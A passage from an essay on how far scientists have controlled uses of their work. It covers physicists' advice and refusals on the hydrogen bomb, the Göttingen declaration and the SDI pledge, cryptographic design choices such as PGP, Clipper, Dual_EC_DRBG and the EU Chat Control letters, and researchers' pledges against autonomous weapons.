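The scientists were also divided, which made them easier to ignore. Teller argued that using the bomb in combat might show people how terrible it was and so help prevent a later nuclear war. The four scientists with the best access to the government had advised against relying on a demonstration. If they had recommended one, officials would have found it harder to dismiss than a petition, but might still have gone ahead with the bombing.

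### How much influence the physicists had

Burja and Lerangis conclude from this history that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Bohr and Szilard had fame, expertise and good arguments, and both met powerful people, but they failed. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved. Palladium makes a similar point by comparing Szilard with Bush. Szilard could collect signatures but had no organisation behind him, while Bush had learned how Washington worked and won Roosevelt's approval for a new research agency in less than ten minutes.

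It helps to ask whose agreement each attempt needed:

| Attempt | Whose agreement it needed | Likely effect on the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Secret patent, 1934–36 | The British navy | None |
| Secrecy pact, 1939 | Every laboratory in the field | None; success might have meant a short delay |
| Censorship, 1940 | Journal editors | Little on Germany; perhaps some delay for the Soviet Union |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Roosevelt | A small early start |
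| Frisch-Peierls memorandum, 1940 | The British government, then the American | Brought the bomb forward, probably into the war |
| Rotblat's departure, 1944 | Nobody | None |
| Bohr's plan, 1944 | Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin | None |
| Franck Report, poll and petition, 1945 | Truman and his advisers | None that anyone can detect |

Burja and Lerangis are right about the appeals for restraint, all of which failed. But Frisch, Peierls and Breit were not decision-makers either, and they got what they asked for. Breit did not need the government's cooperation, and Frisch and Peierls offered the British government a weapon in the middle of a war. Governments were much harder to persuade when Bohr and Szilard asked them to share an advantage or delay using one.

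Ord credits the physicists with foresight and some notable successes, but doubts that their efforts did good overall. Soviet spies obtained some of their technical work, which helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner. The physicists' greatest influence was in making the bomb arrive sooner, which many of them later regretted.

The physicists had more success after the war, when they could campaign in public. Szilard helped lead a campaign in Congress and the press against military control of nuclear research, and the Atomic Energy Act put it under civilian control. Groves was annoyed and suspected Szilard of writing the law.

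## Physicists' advice and refusals after 1945

The Atomic Energy Act also gave a few physicists an official way to advise decision-makers, which Bohr and Szilard had lacked. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, and a General Advisory Committee of scientists to advise it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

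In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller, Lawrence and several politicians wanted America to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion in heavy hydrogen. The commission consulted its nine advisers. Eight met in late October, and none supported the programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that engineers could make a hydrogen bomb as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel, which was cheap. The version under discussion would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, so using it would kill huge numbers of civilians. Six members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Both groups thought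 that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America could retaliate well enough with the atomic bombs it already had.

The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, stresses this forecast in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* because critics later accused Oppenheimer of making the prospects look worse than they were. York adds that the advisers weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. In their report, they also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

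In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told President Truman that three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme. The commissioners warned that an all-out effort would need scientists' support and might not get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. But military chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman announced that work on it would continue.

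The advisers never organised a refusal, so nobody found out whether the commissioners' warning was right. Oppenheimer stayed on the committee, and Fermi went to Los Alamos that summer to help with the calculations. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", stopped opposing the work. America tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, three years after the committee's report.

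The advice harmed Oppenheimer more than it hindered work on the bomb. A government lawyer questioned him about it at a security hearing in 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recorded that Oppenheimer conceded the majority had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. The government then withdrew his security clearance.

York later judged that the committee had been basically correct. If its members had refused to help, they would probably at most have delayed the bomb, because the hardest person to replace was Teller, who had campaigned for it for years.

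### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery and that the German army needed them. A week later, eighteen prominent nuclear scientists replied in the newspapers. Several of them, including Heisenberg, had worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project. Their *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957) stated that none of the eighteen would take any part in producing, testing or using atomic weapons. It also urged West Germany to give up such weapons voluntarily, and explained that a single tactical bomb could do about as much damage as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

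Adenauer's government met five of the signers within days. It announced that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for their help. This conceded little, because West Germany had already promised its allies not to make such weapons on its territory.

The political scientist Lorenz concludes in *Protest der Physiker* (2011) that the declaration affected government policy for a few months at most. Adenauer soon pressed the Americans for nuclear weapons, and secret talks with France and Italy about building a bomb together continued until Charles de Gaulle ended them in 1958. By 1963, the German army had launchers for American warheads, which it could fire only if both governments agreed. Lorenz thinks West Germany never got its own bomb because its allies wouldn't allow it.

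*Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release from the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft (German Physical Society), gives the scientists more credit, stating that the debate they started contributed substantially to the government's change of course. Lorenz has the better evidence, because the government kept pursuing nuclear weapons after the protest. The declaration did influence the opposition parties, which adopted its demands for that year's election, but Adenauer won an absolute majority.

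No German government ever asked the eighteen to build a bomb, so nobody knows what their refusal would have achieved. Because the country had few nuclear physicists, it might have caused a serious delay, though a joint project with France could have used French physicists.

### The pledge against missile defence

In 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme on lasers, particle beams and other ways to destroy missiles in flight. In spring 1985, its science office began recruiting at universities and soon reported about 3,000 inquiries from scientists.

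According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, James Ionson, who ran the office, told university researchers that their participation would lend the programme prestige and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. MIT's president protested that the university would not let itself be used this way.

Postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund had begun a campaign at Cornell in May against accepting the money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. Extracts published by the American Physical Society (APS) show that signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that taking part would legitimise a programme of "dubious scientific validity", and hoped to persuade the public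 and Congress to reject it.

The organisers therefore wanted to withhold both labour and approval from the programme. *Interface with the Public*, an APS ethics exercise about the pledge, notes that people who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*) that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reconsider it.

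Published totals differ because the pledge kept gaining signatures. In October 1985, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. A September 1986 count, reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, was more than 6,500, including 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments. By October, organisers put the total at nearly 7,000. Some counts also included researchers who were neither faculty nor students.

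Because a petition shows only its signers' views, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. Physics Today reported that they opposed deploying a system by 62% to 23% but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Most physicists thus shared the signers' doubts about the system but not their objection to all research on it.

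### Whose labour the programme needed

The 3,000 inquiries suggest that the office had plenty of scientists to choose from. They don't show that the pledge failed, because they came before most people signed and an inquiry isn't an application. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had some interest in SDI contracts, as Physics Today reported in November 1985. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals. Charles writes in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that for Shealy the programme wasn't about shooting down missiles. People can more easily accept money from a weapons programme when their own part looks harmless.

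An SDI official also pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research and claimed that only a small share of engineers and technical staff had signed. The programme could have lost many university physicists and still carried on at companies and government laboratories.

Scientists at those laboratories wrote their own letter, which more than 2,000 people had signed by October 1986. They asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not pledge to refuse the work. Laboratory staff rarely choose who funds them, so for some of them a pledge would have meant offering to resign. The people whose refusal could have hurt the programme most would therefore have risked their jobs, while many signers at universities gave up money they would never have sought.

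The pledge also met organised opposition. In 1986, about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined a committee supporting SDI. They argued that it was unscientific to oppose the programme so early in its development. They were far fewer than the pledge's signatories, but they included several former heads of major research institutions.

Jack Ruina of MIT had deep concerns about SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists should judge one another's research on its merits, and that pressing colleagues to support a political cause would damage academic life. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that research funding is itself a product of politics, so scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others why.

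Ruina had a point about junior researchers, who might fear offending the professors who decide their careers. But officials, who controlled the money, applied pressure too. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* quotes a senior Pentagon official who didn't want the Pentagon's research funds going to outspoken critics of its aims. The pledge left each scientist free to decide, and campaigners at Cornell dropped an early idea of banning SDI research from the campus.

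### What happened to the money and the shield

Congress gave SDI much less than the administration requested, but still increased its budget quickly. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from *SDI*, a January 1987 article in Physics Today.

| Fiscal year | Planned before Reagan's speech | Requested for SDI | Approved by Congress | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 19% |
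| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 22% |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 35% |

The 1985 fiscal year began in October 1984, seven months before the Cornell campaign, so Congress had started cutting SDI budget requests before anyone signed the pledge. Congress cut later requests more deeply, but those requests had also more than doubled. Even in 1987, the programme received 39% more than the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech. SDI and the Pentagon were also paying for a growing share of American physics research while the petitions circulated.

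Funding then stayed at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year until the early 1990s. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993 and concentrated on ground-based defences. America began deploying a small ground-based system in 2004 but never built the shield Reagan described. In 2025, President Trump ordered a new national shield, now called Golden Dome, whose plans again include interceptors in space.

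The end of the Cold War probably did more to end the programme than the pledge did, because it removed the threat of a massive Soviet attack. But it came too late to explain the cuts of 1985 to 1987. The pledge may have made those cuts slightly deeper by denying SDI some of the academic approval that Ionson wanted. There is little sign that the pledge left the programme short of researchers.

### Technical criticism compared with refusal

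The best-known technical criticism came from an APS panel that studied lasers and particle beams and reported in April 1987 that there had been too little progress to judge whether these weapons could ever work in a missile defence. Gwynne explains in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that this cast doubt on recent moves to deploy a simple system early.

The report came too late to affect the budgets in the table, and it's hard to see a sudden effect on the next one. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, expected Congress to cut the 1988 request from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less, a cut of at least 28%. The cut the year before was 27% by Scribner's figures, which use a lower request for 1987 than the table does.

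Earlier technical criticism is more likely to have influenced Congress. In 1986, aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people working on SDI and found nothing to justify officials' talk of breakthroughs. That May, 49 senators, including nine Republicans, complained in a letter that the programme's budget had grown faster than its technology.

Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control expert in Reagan's State Department, had said that any missile defense system must survive an attack and cost less to maintain than the Soviet Union would spend to overwhelm it. Physicists who pointed to cheap decoys and other countermeasures were therefore applying a test that the government already accepted.

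But Congress had other reasons to cut SDI, including budget pressure and fear of undermining the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Some of the programme's supporters lost their seats in the November 1986 elections. Technical doubts may have mattered mainly because they gave politicians who already disliked the programme a respectable reason to spend less on it.

The pledge can't be fully separated from this criticism, because its signers also questioned whether SDI was scientifically sound. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, examines how the organisers crossed the boundary between science and politics. A senator who learned that most leading physics professors had signed might have taken the signatures as expert advice that the shield would fail. The signatures would then have mattered even if none of the signers had ever wanted SDI money.

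Technical criticism seems to have influenced SDI more than the refusal did, but telling a government that a weapon won't work encourages it to look for one that will. SDI's managers shelved space-based lasers and put more effort into interceptor missiles, while some conservatives in Congress proposed a simpler, mostly ground-based system that America could deploy sooner.

Technical objections also can't stop a weapon that works. In 1949 the advisers admitted that the hydrogen bomb was probably feasible, so they had only moral and strategic objections, which Truman could overrule. Once Teller and Ulam had found a practical design, even Oppenheimer stopped objecting.

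## Cryptography: intentions built into the design

Physicists who wanted to limit how others used their work had to persuade governments, which mostly refused. Cryptographers, who design ways to keep data secret and to prove who sent it, can sometimes build a limit into the product itself. If Langdon Winner was right that a design can embody political choices, cryptography is a good place to look for examples.

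### How end-to-end encryption works

Two people who want to exchange secret messages need a shared key, but everything they send each other passes through the operator's server. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976. Both phones start with two public numbers, say 23 and 5. Alice's phone picks a secret number, 3, works out 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. Bob's phone picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Alice's phone then raises Bob's 17 to the power 3, and Bob's phone raises Alice's 10 to the power 7. After dividing by 23 again, both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key.

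The server has received 23, 5, 10 and 17, but neither secret number. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error. Messaging apps use a more elaborate version with numbers about 77 digits long, and no publicly known method can recover the secrets with existing computers.

The operator can't read the messages, even if its owners change their minds or a court orders it to, because the keys exist only on the users' phones. This is a firmer limit than behaviour trained into an AI model, which further training can remove. Signal's app also keeps replacing its keys and deleting the old ones, so someone who records the encrypted traffic and later seizes a phone can't recover messages the owner has deleted.

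The operator may still see metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. WhatsApp keeps more of it than Signal, which keeps almost none. Anyone who unlocks or hacks a phone can read whatever its owner can. The operator can also change the app, or send Alice its own number in place of Bob's, so that she unknowingly shares a key with the operator. Users can detect that swap by comparing a code on their two phones, but few do. Until 2021, the FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, whose app sent investigators a copy of every message.

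End-to-end encryption limits who can read a message, but not who can use the app. In March 2025, senior American officials used Signal to discuss imminent air strikes in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist in the chat. The encryption worked as intended, but Signal's designers could not control whether people used their app to coordinate an attack.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. The Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Zimmermann wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption before any such law passed.

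American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

PGP did protect some of the people Zimmermann had in mind. Human rights groups used it, and so did Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 exposed mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA). Criminals used it too. Most people never used it, partly because it was hard to use. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

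The methods behind PGP had been public since the 1970s, so another programmer would probably have released something similar within a few years. Zimmermann's main influence may have been making strong encryption freely available before the government settled on a policy.

Meanwhile, the government tried to build the opposite intention into hardware. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and many cryptographers objected, and about 50,000 people signed an online petition against it.

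In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the Clipper chip. At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data that police would need to find its key, and the receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The call would still be encrypted just as strongly, but police could not decrypt it.

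The Clipper plan had failed by 1996. Blaze's discovery embarrassed officials, but the chip had other problems. Nobody had to buy it, foreign customers didn't want phones that the US government could tap, and programs like PGP offered encryption without giving anyone else a copy of the key. Few people wanted the chip, so it is hard to tell how much the protesters contributed to its failure.

### From Signal to WhatsApp

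PGP users had to manage their own keys. Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin designed the Signal protocol so that users would hardly notice it. Signal's app uses the protocol to agree on keys and encrypt messages. WhatsApp began adopting it in 2014 and had turned it on for all of its more than one billion users by April 2016. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, said this was partly because he grew up in the Soviet Union, where people couldn't speak freely.

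The founders' support seems to have brought end-to-end encryption to WhatsApp much sooner than it would otherwise have come. Apple's iMessage had used it since 2011, so WhatsApp might have adopted some form of it anyway. But Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014, also owned Messenger, and didn't make end-to-end encryption the default there until December 2023, more than seven years after WhatsApp did. The two apps differ in other ways that could explain some of the gap.

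WhatsApp's encryption also lasted longer than a promise about privacy. When Facebook bought the company, Koum assured users that its respect for their privacy would not change. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Both founders had left by the end of 2018 after disagreements with Facebook, but the encryption stayed. Facebook could have removed it in an update, but a billion users and many journalists would have noticed.

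### Tor and Bitcoin

In the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began working on ways to hide who communicates with whom online. Tor, which grew out of this work, encrypts traffic in layers and sends it through three computers, usually run by volunteers. Only the first computer can identify the user, and only the last can identify the website she is visiting.

If only American officials had used Tor, anyone seen connecting to it could have been identified as one. The designers needed many other users, so they released Tor to the public in the early 2000s. Dissidents, journalists, spies and police officers began using it, and so did the customers of Silk Road, an online drug market that ran from 2011 to 2013.

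Eric Jardine and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 6.7% of Tor's users on an average day connected to hidden sites, which host much of the network's illegal trade. The share was 7.8% in politically free countries and 4.8% in unfree ones. Some people use hidden sites legally, so these figures are only a rough guide to criminal use.

The NSA, another part of the American government, couldn't easily undo the anonymity that the Navy had paid for. In a 2012 presentation that Snowden leaked, its staff conceded that they would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time, though they could identify a small fraction.

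Bitcoin's unknown creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed it in 2008 as electronic cash that people could send each other without a bank. Nakamoto's rules capped the supply at 21 million coins, and the cap has held because the computers that run the network reject any transaction that breaks it. But most owners seem to hold Bitcoin as an investment rather than as cash, often through exchanges and funds, which are the kind of middlemen Nakamoto wanted to avoid. Criminals also use it to collect ransoms.

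After payment companies cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, some Bitcoin supporters wanted it to take donations in Bitcoin. In December 2010, Nakamoto publicly asked WikiLeaks not to, fearing that the attention would destroy Bitcoin while it was still small. WikiLeaks began accepting Bitcoin six months later, and Bitcoin's design gave Nakamoto no way to stop it.

### A back door in a standard

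A designer can also hide an intention from the people who use the design. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, the American standards agency NIST approved several methods for generating random numbers. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*, that changes at each step. Mathematicians have a way of multiplying such points by ordinary numbers. The generator gives out most of *sQ* as its random output, and makes its next secret number from *sP*. An outsider who sees *sQ* normally can't work out *sP*. But suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Then

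*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*.

Anyone who knows *d* can therefore take one piece of output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, find the next secret number and predict all later output.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that the NSA could have done this. The method was also slow, so companies had little reason to choose it, yet the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used toolkit. Newspapers later reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately planted a weakness in the standard. In December 2013, the journalist Joseph Menn reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the method the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

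The backdoor that the NSA apparently intended stayed in products for about six years after outsiders had described it. But the agency couldn't control who else exploited it. Juniper Networks used the method in its firewalls, with its own choice of *Q*. In 2012, intruders got into the company's code and replaced that *Q* with another, which would have let them read traffic that the firewalls encrypted. Juniper didn't discover the change until 2015.

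### Rogaway's criticism of the field

Snowden's disclosures led some cryptographers to ask whether they had been working on the wrong problems. At a meeting of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) in Copenhagen in May 2014, Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, reminded members that their charter required them to serve the public welfare, and proposed a statement, according to the published minutes (IACR, 2014). The members unanimously adopted the Copenhagen Resolution, which "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards". It also called for faster research on protecting privacy from governments and companies, but didn't commit any member to do it.

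In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), an essay and lecture, Rogaway argued that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what with which information, and is therefore political even for people who treat it as a branch of mathematics. The lecture's slides began with Hiroshima, the trial of Nazi doctors and the environmental movement as the events that had shaped scientists' sense of responsibility. Rogaway argued that cryptographers had largely failed to live up to this responsibility, and called their inability to resist mass surveillance a failure of the field.

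Rogaway put much of the blame on cryptographers' choice of problems. In 1981, David Chaum described a way to send email without revealing who was writing to whom, but Rogaway thought leading cryptographers had neglected this kind of work in favour of more abstract questions. They had also put a lot of effort into identity-based encryption, in which a central authority creates everyone's private keys and so can read everyone's messages. Rogaway urged them to build practical tools against surveillance and to think carefully before taking military money.

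Early replies were mostly friendly. A post on a Bristol cryptography blog, *Asiacrypt 2015* (2015), called the lecture's political subject refreshing. In a mailing list post, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Senderek (2015) agreed that the field's moral dimension was fundamental, because cryptography can empower people or take away their freedom. The researcher alinush recalled in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work* that the essay had given much-needed reassurance to a graduate student struggling to find a direction. These replies show that Rogaway encouraged people who were already sympathetic, but not that the field changed its priorities.

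Some colleagues were more cautious about politics, and others wanted to go further. At the association's 2015 meeting, one member asked whether the association should thank Snowden, and another answered that this would need a formal vote because of who the members were (IACR, 2015). In a 2020 lecture, "Crypto for the People", Seny Kamara argued that even cryptographers who worry about surveillance tend to overlook the needs of marginalised groups.

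There is also a practical objection to Rogaway's diagnosis. Much of the data the NSA collected was easy to read because companies hadn't encrypted it, although they already had good methods. WhatsApp protected a billion people with ideas that were mostly decades old. More research on Chaum's problem might have done a lot to hide metadata, but the content of messages went unprotected because too few companies were willing to use what cryptographers had already invented.

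### The letters against message scanning

Cryptographers have also had to defend encryption that is already in use. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law to let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Its opponents call it Chat Control. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service can't read its users' messages, so the app would have had to search them on the user's phone, before encrypting them or after decrypting them. This method, called client-side scanning, changes the app but not the mathematics of the encryption.

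More than 300 scientists from over 30 countries objected in a July 2023 letter, which the German news site netzpolitik.org reprinted in *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg*. Scanners recognise known images by a kind of fingerprint, which should stay nearly the same if someone crops or recolours the picture. The signers pointed out that people can alter an illegal image slightly to change its fingerprint, or make an innocent image that matches an illegal one. They also expected an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose a service carries a billion images a day, 10,000 of them illegal, and a scanner catches all of those but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent images. About 99% of its roughly one million daily alerts would be false.

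The scientists wrote again as the proposal changed. These are four of their letters:

| Letter | What they opposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, over 300 signers | Compulsory scanning, including of encrypted apps | Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages that November |
| September 2025, over 500 signers | Denmark's attempt to revive compulsory scanning | Denmark gave up the attempt that autumn |
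| November 2025 | Risks that remained in Denmark's voluntary version | National governments agreed on that version days later |
| December 2026, over 600 signers | Scanning the messages of people who aren't suspects | Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December |

Governments dropped compulsory scanning but kept voluntary scanning, although scientists had criticised both, so the scientists' expertise was not enough to decide the matter. The clearest difference was that only the voluntary version had enough votes to pass. According to Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, a campaigner's report on the September 2025 letter, seven governments already opposed the Danish plan, and Germany could give them the numbers to block it. That October, Germany came out against scanning people without suspicion.

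Other critics raised similar objections, some of them earlier. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text of the European CSA* (2025) cites an April 2023 opinion by the governments' own legal advisers, which predates the first letter in the table. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, attributes the failure of compulsory scanning to data-protection law, fear of mass surveillance and opposition from several governments, and mentions the German Bar Association's concerns in particular. heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* notes that Signal had said it would leave the EU if the plan became law. Reuters' *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025) describes the result as a victory for Google, Meta and privacy activists, and as part of a wider pushback against regulation led by President Trump.

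The letters may still have helped by assuring hesitant governments that the technical objections were sound, though only ministers' own papers could confirm that.

Not everyone regards the outcome as a success. Eurochild, a network of children's rights groups, complained that child protection had fallen behind the growth of online abuse because of years without an agreement. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), Hungary objected that the governments' position made no significant progress on protecting children.

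Parliament has resisted voluntary scanning as well. In March 2026, it voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary rules that allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages, and the rules lapsed in April. In July, the EU brought them back until April 2028, after what *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes as a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president. These rules expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

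*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. Parliament wants to allow searches only of suspects, with a judge's approval. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the researchers support this. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages, including for new abuse images and for adults who approach children for sex.

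In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the journalist Markus Reuter (2026) describes a later leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' phones. Signal could refuse, but users of other apps would again depend on the operator's goodwill. If the meeting on 8 December ends without a deal, the temporary rules will remain in force until April 2028.

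## Robotics, drones and computer vision: pledges against weapons

Roboticists can rarely build limits on use into their products, as cryptographers sometimes can. A robot that carries a camera over rough ground can also carry a rifle, and software that keeps a survey drone level works just as well on one carrying explosives. Researchers in these fields have therefore relied mostly on promises and appeals to governments.

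### The 2015 letter and the UN talks

In July 2015, the AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter in Buenos Aires that called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it at its launch (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signers. By 2020, 4,500 researchers had signed, according to Belfield.

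The proposed ban was narrow. The letter, copied in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015), gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria, and excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target. The signers promised nothing about their own work, so the letter can only be judged by what governments did.

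Governments had agreed in late 2013 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that bans blinding lasers. So the letter didn't start the discussions, but it may have added to pressure for the formal talks that began in November 2017. Belfield credits AI researchers, some of whom had campaigned since 2013, with putting the subject firmly on the international agenda.

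Agreement has been much harder to reach because the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In November 2025, more than 150 countries voted for a UN resolution urging the convention's expert group to finish drafting the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even a decision there to open negotiations would have left a treaty years away, and in December 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

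### The 2018 pledge

Without a ban, some researchers made promises about their own conduct. In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, announced a pledge signed by 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, University College London and Clearpath Robotics. Hassabis, Russell and Elon Musk signed personally. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), this was the first time those involved had individually promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

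Signers of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who do. The pledge includes no way to check whether they keep it and no penalty if they don't. DeepMind's owner, Google, did not sign, and neither did the large arms manufacturers. Many signers would never have worked on such weapons anyway, and the same was true of the pledge against missile defence.

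The definition also allows a lot of work on weapons. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Musk's SpaceX was competing in a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of drones that follow spoken commands. Whether that breaks Musk's promise depends on whether the drones would choose their own targets, and a company can build nearly all of such a system before anyone has to decide whether they will. The pledge has been of some use to employees, since DeepMind staff have cited it when objecting to their employer's military contracts.

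### The KAIST boycott

A few months before the pledge, a much smaller group of researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, and got an answer within days. In February 2018, KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that it was working on weapons such as armed quadcopters. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), AI researchers from 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for this assurance and not received it.

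The organisers planned to release the letter on 4 April. When a reporter asked KAIST about it, Shin denied any intention of building such weapons and gave the assurance in almost the same words the researchers had used. The 56 signers then ended the boycott, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’*.

The assurance did not cover military AI in general. NDTV reported that the centre would still work on command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and recognising and tracking objects. Engineers could use several of these in a weapon. Nobody defined "meaningful human control" or arranged to inspect the centre, and Hanwha promised nothing. The Korea Times (2018) reported that Walsh, who organised the boycott, said Shin's reply left some questions unanswered.

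If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST had never planned to build these weapons and the boycott changed only what it said in public. If the media reports were right, the boycott may have stopped a project or moved it to Hanwha. Either way, the boycott shows that a few dozen people can get a quick response when they can withhold something an institution needs. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and a university that wants to be among the world's best can't easily do without such colleagues. It also helped that the signers asked for something KAIST could grant without closing the centre.

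### The robot makers' promise

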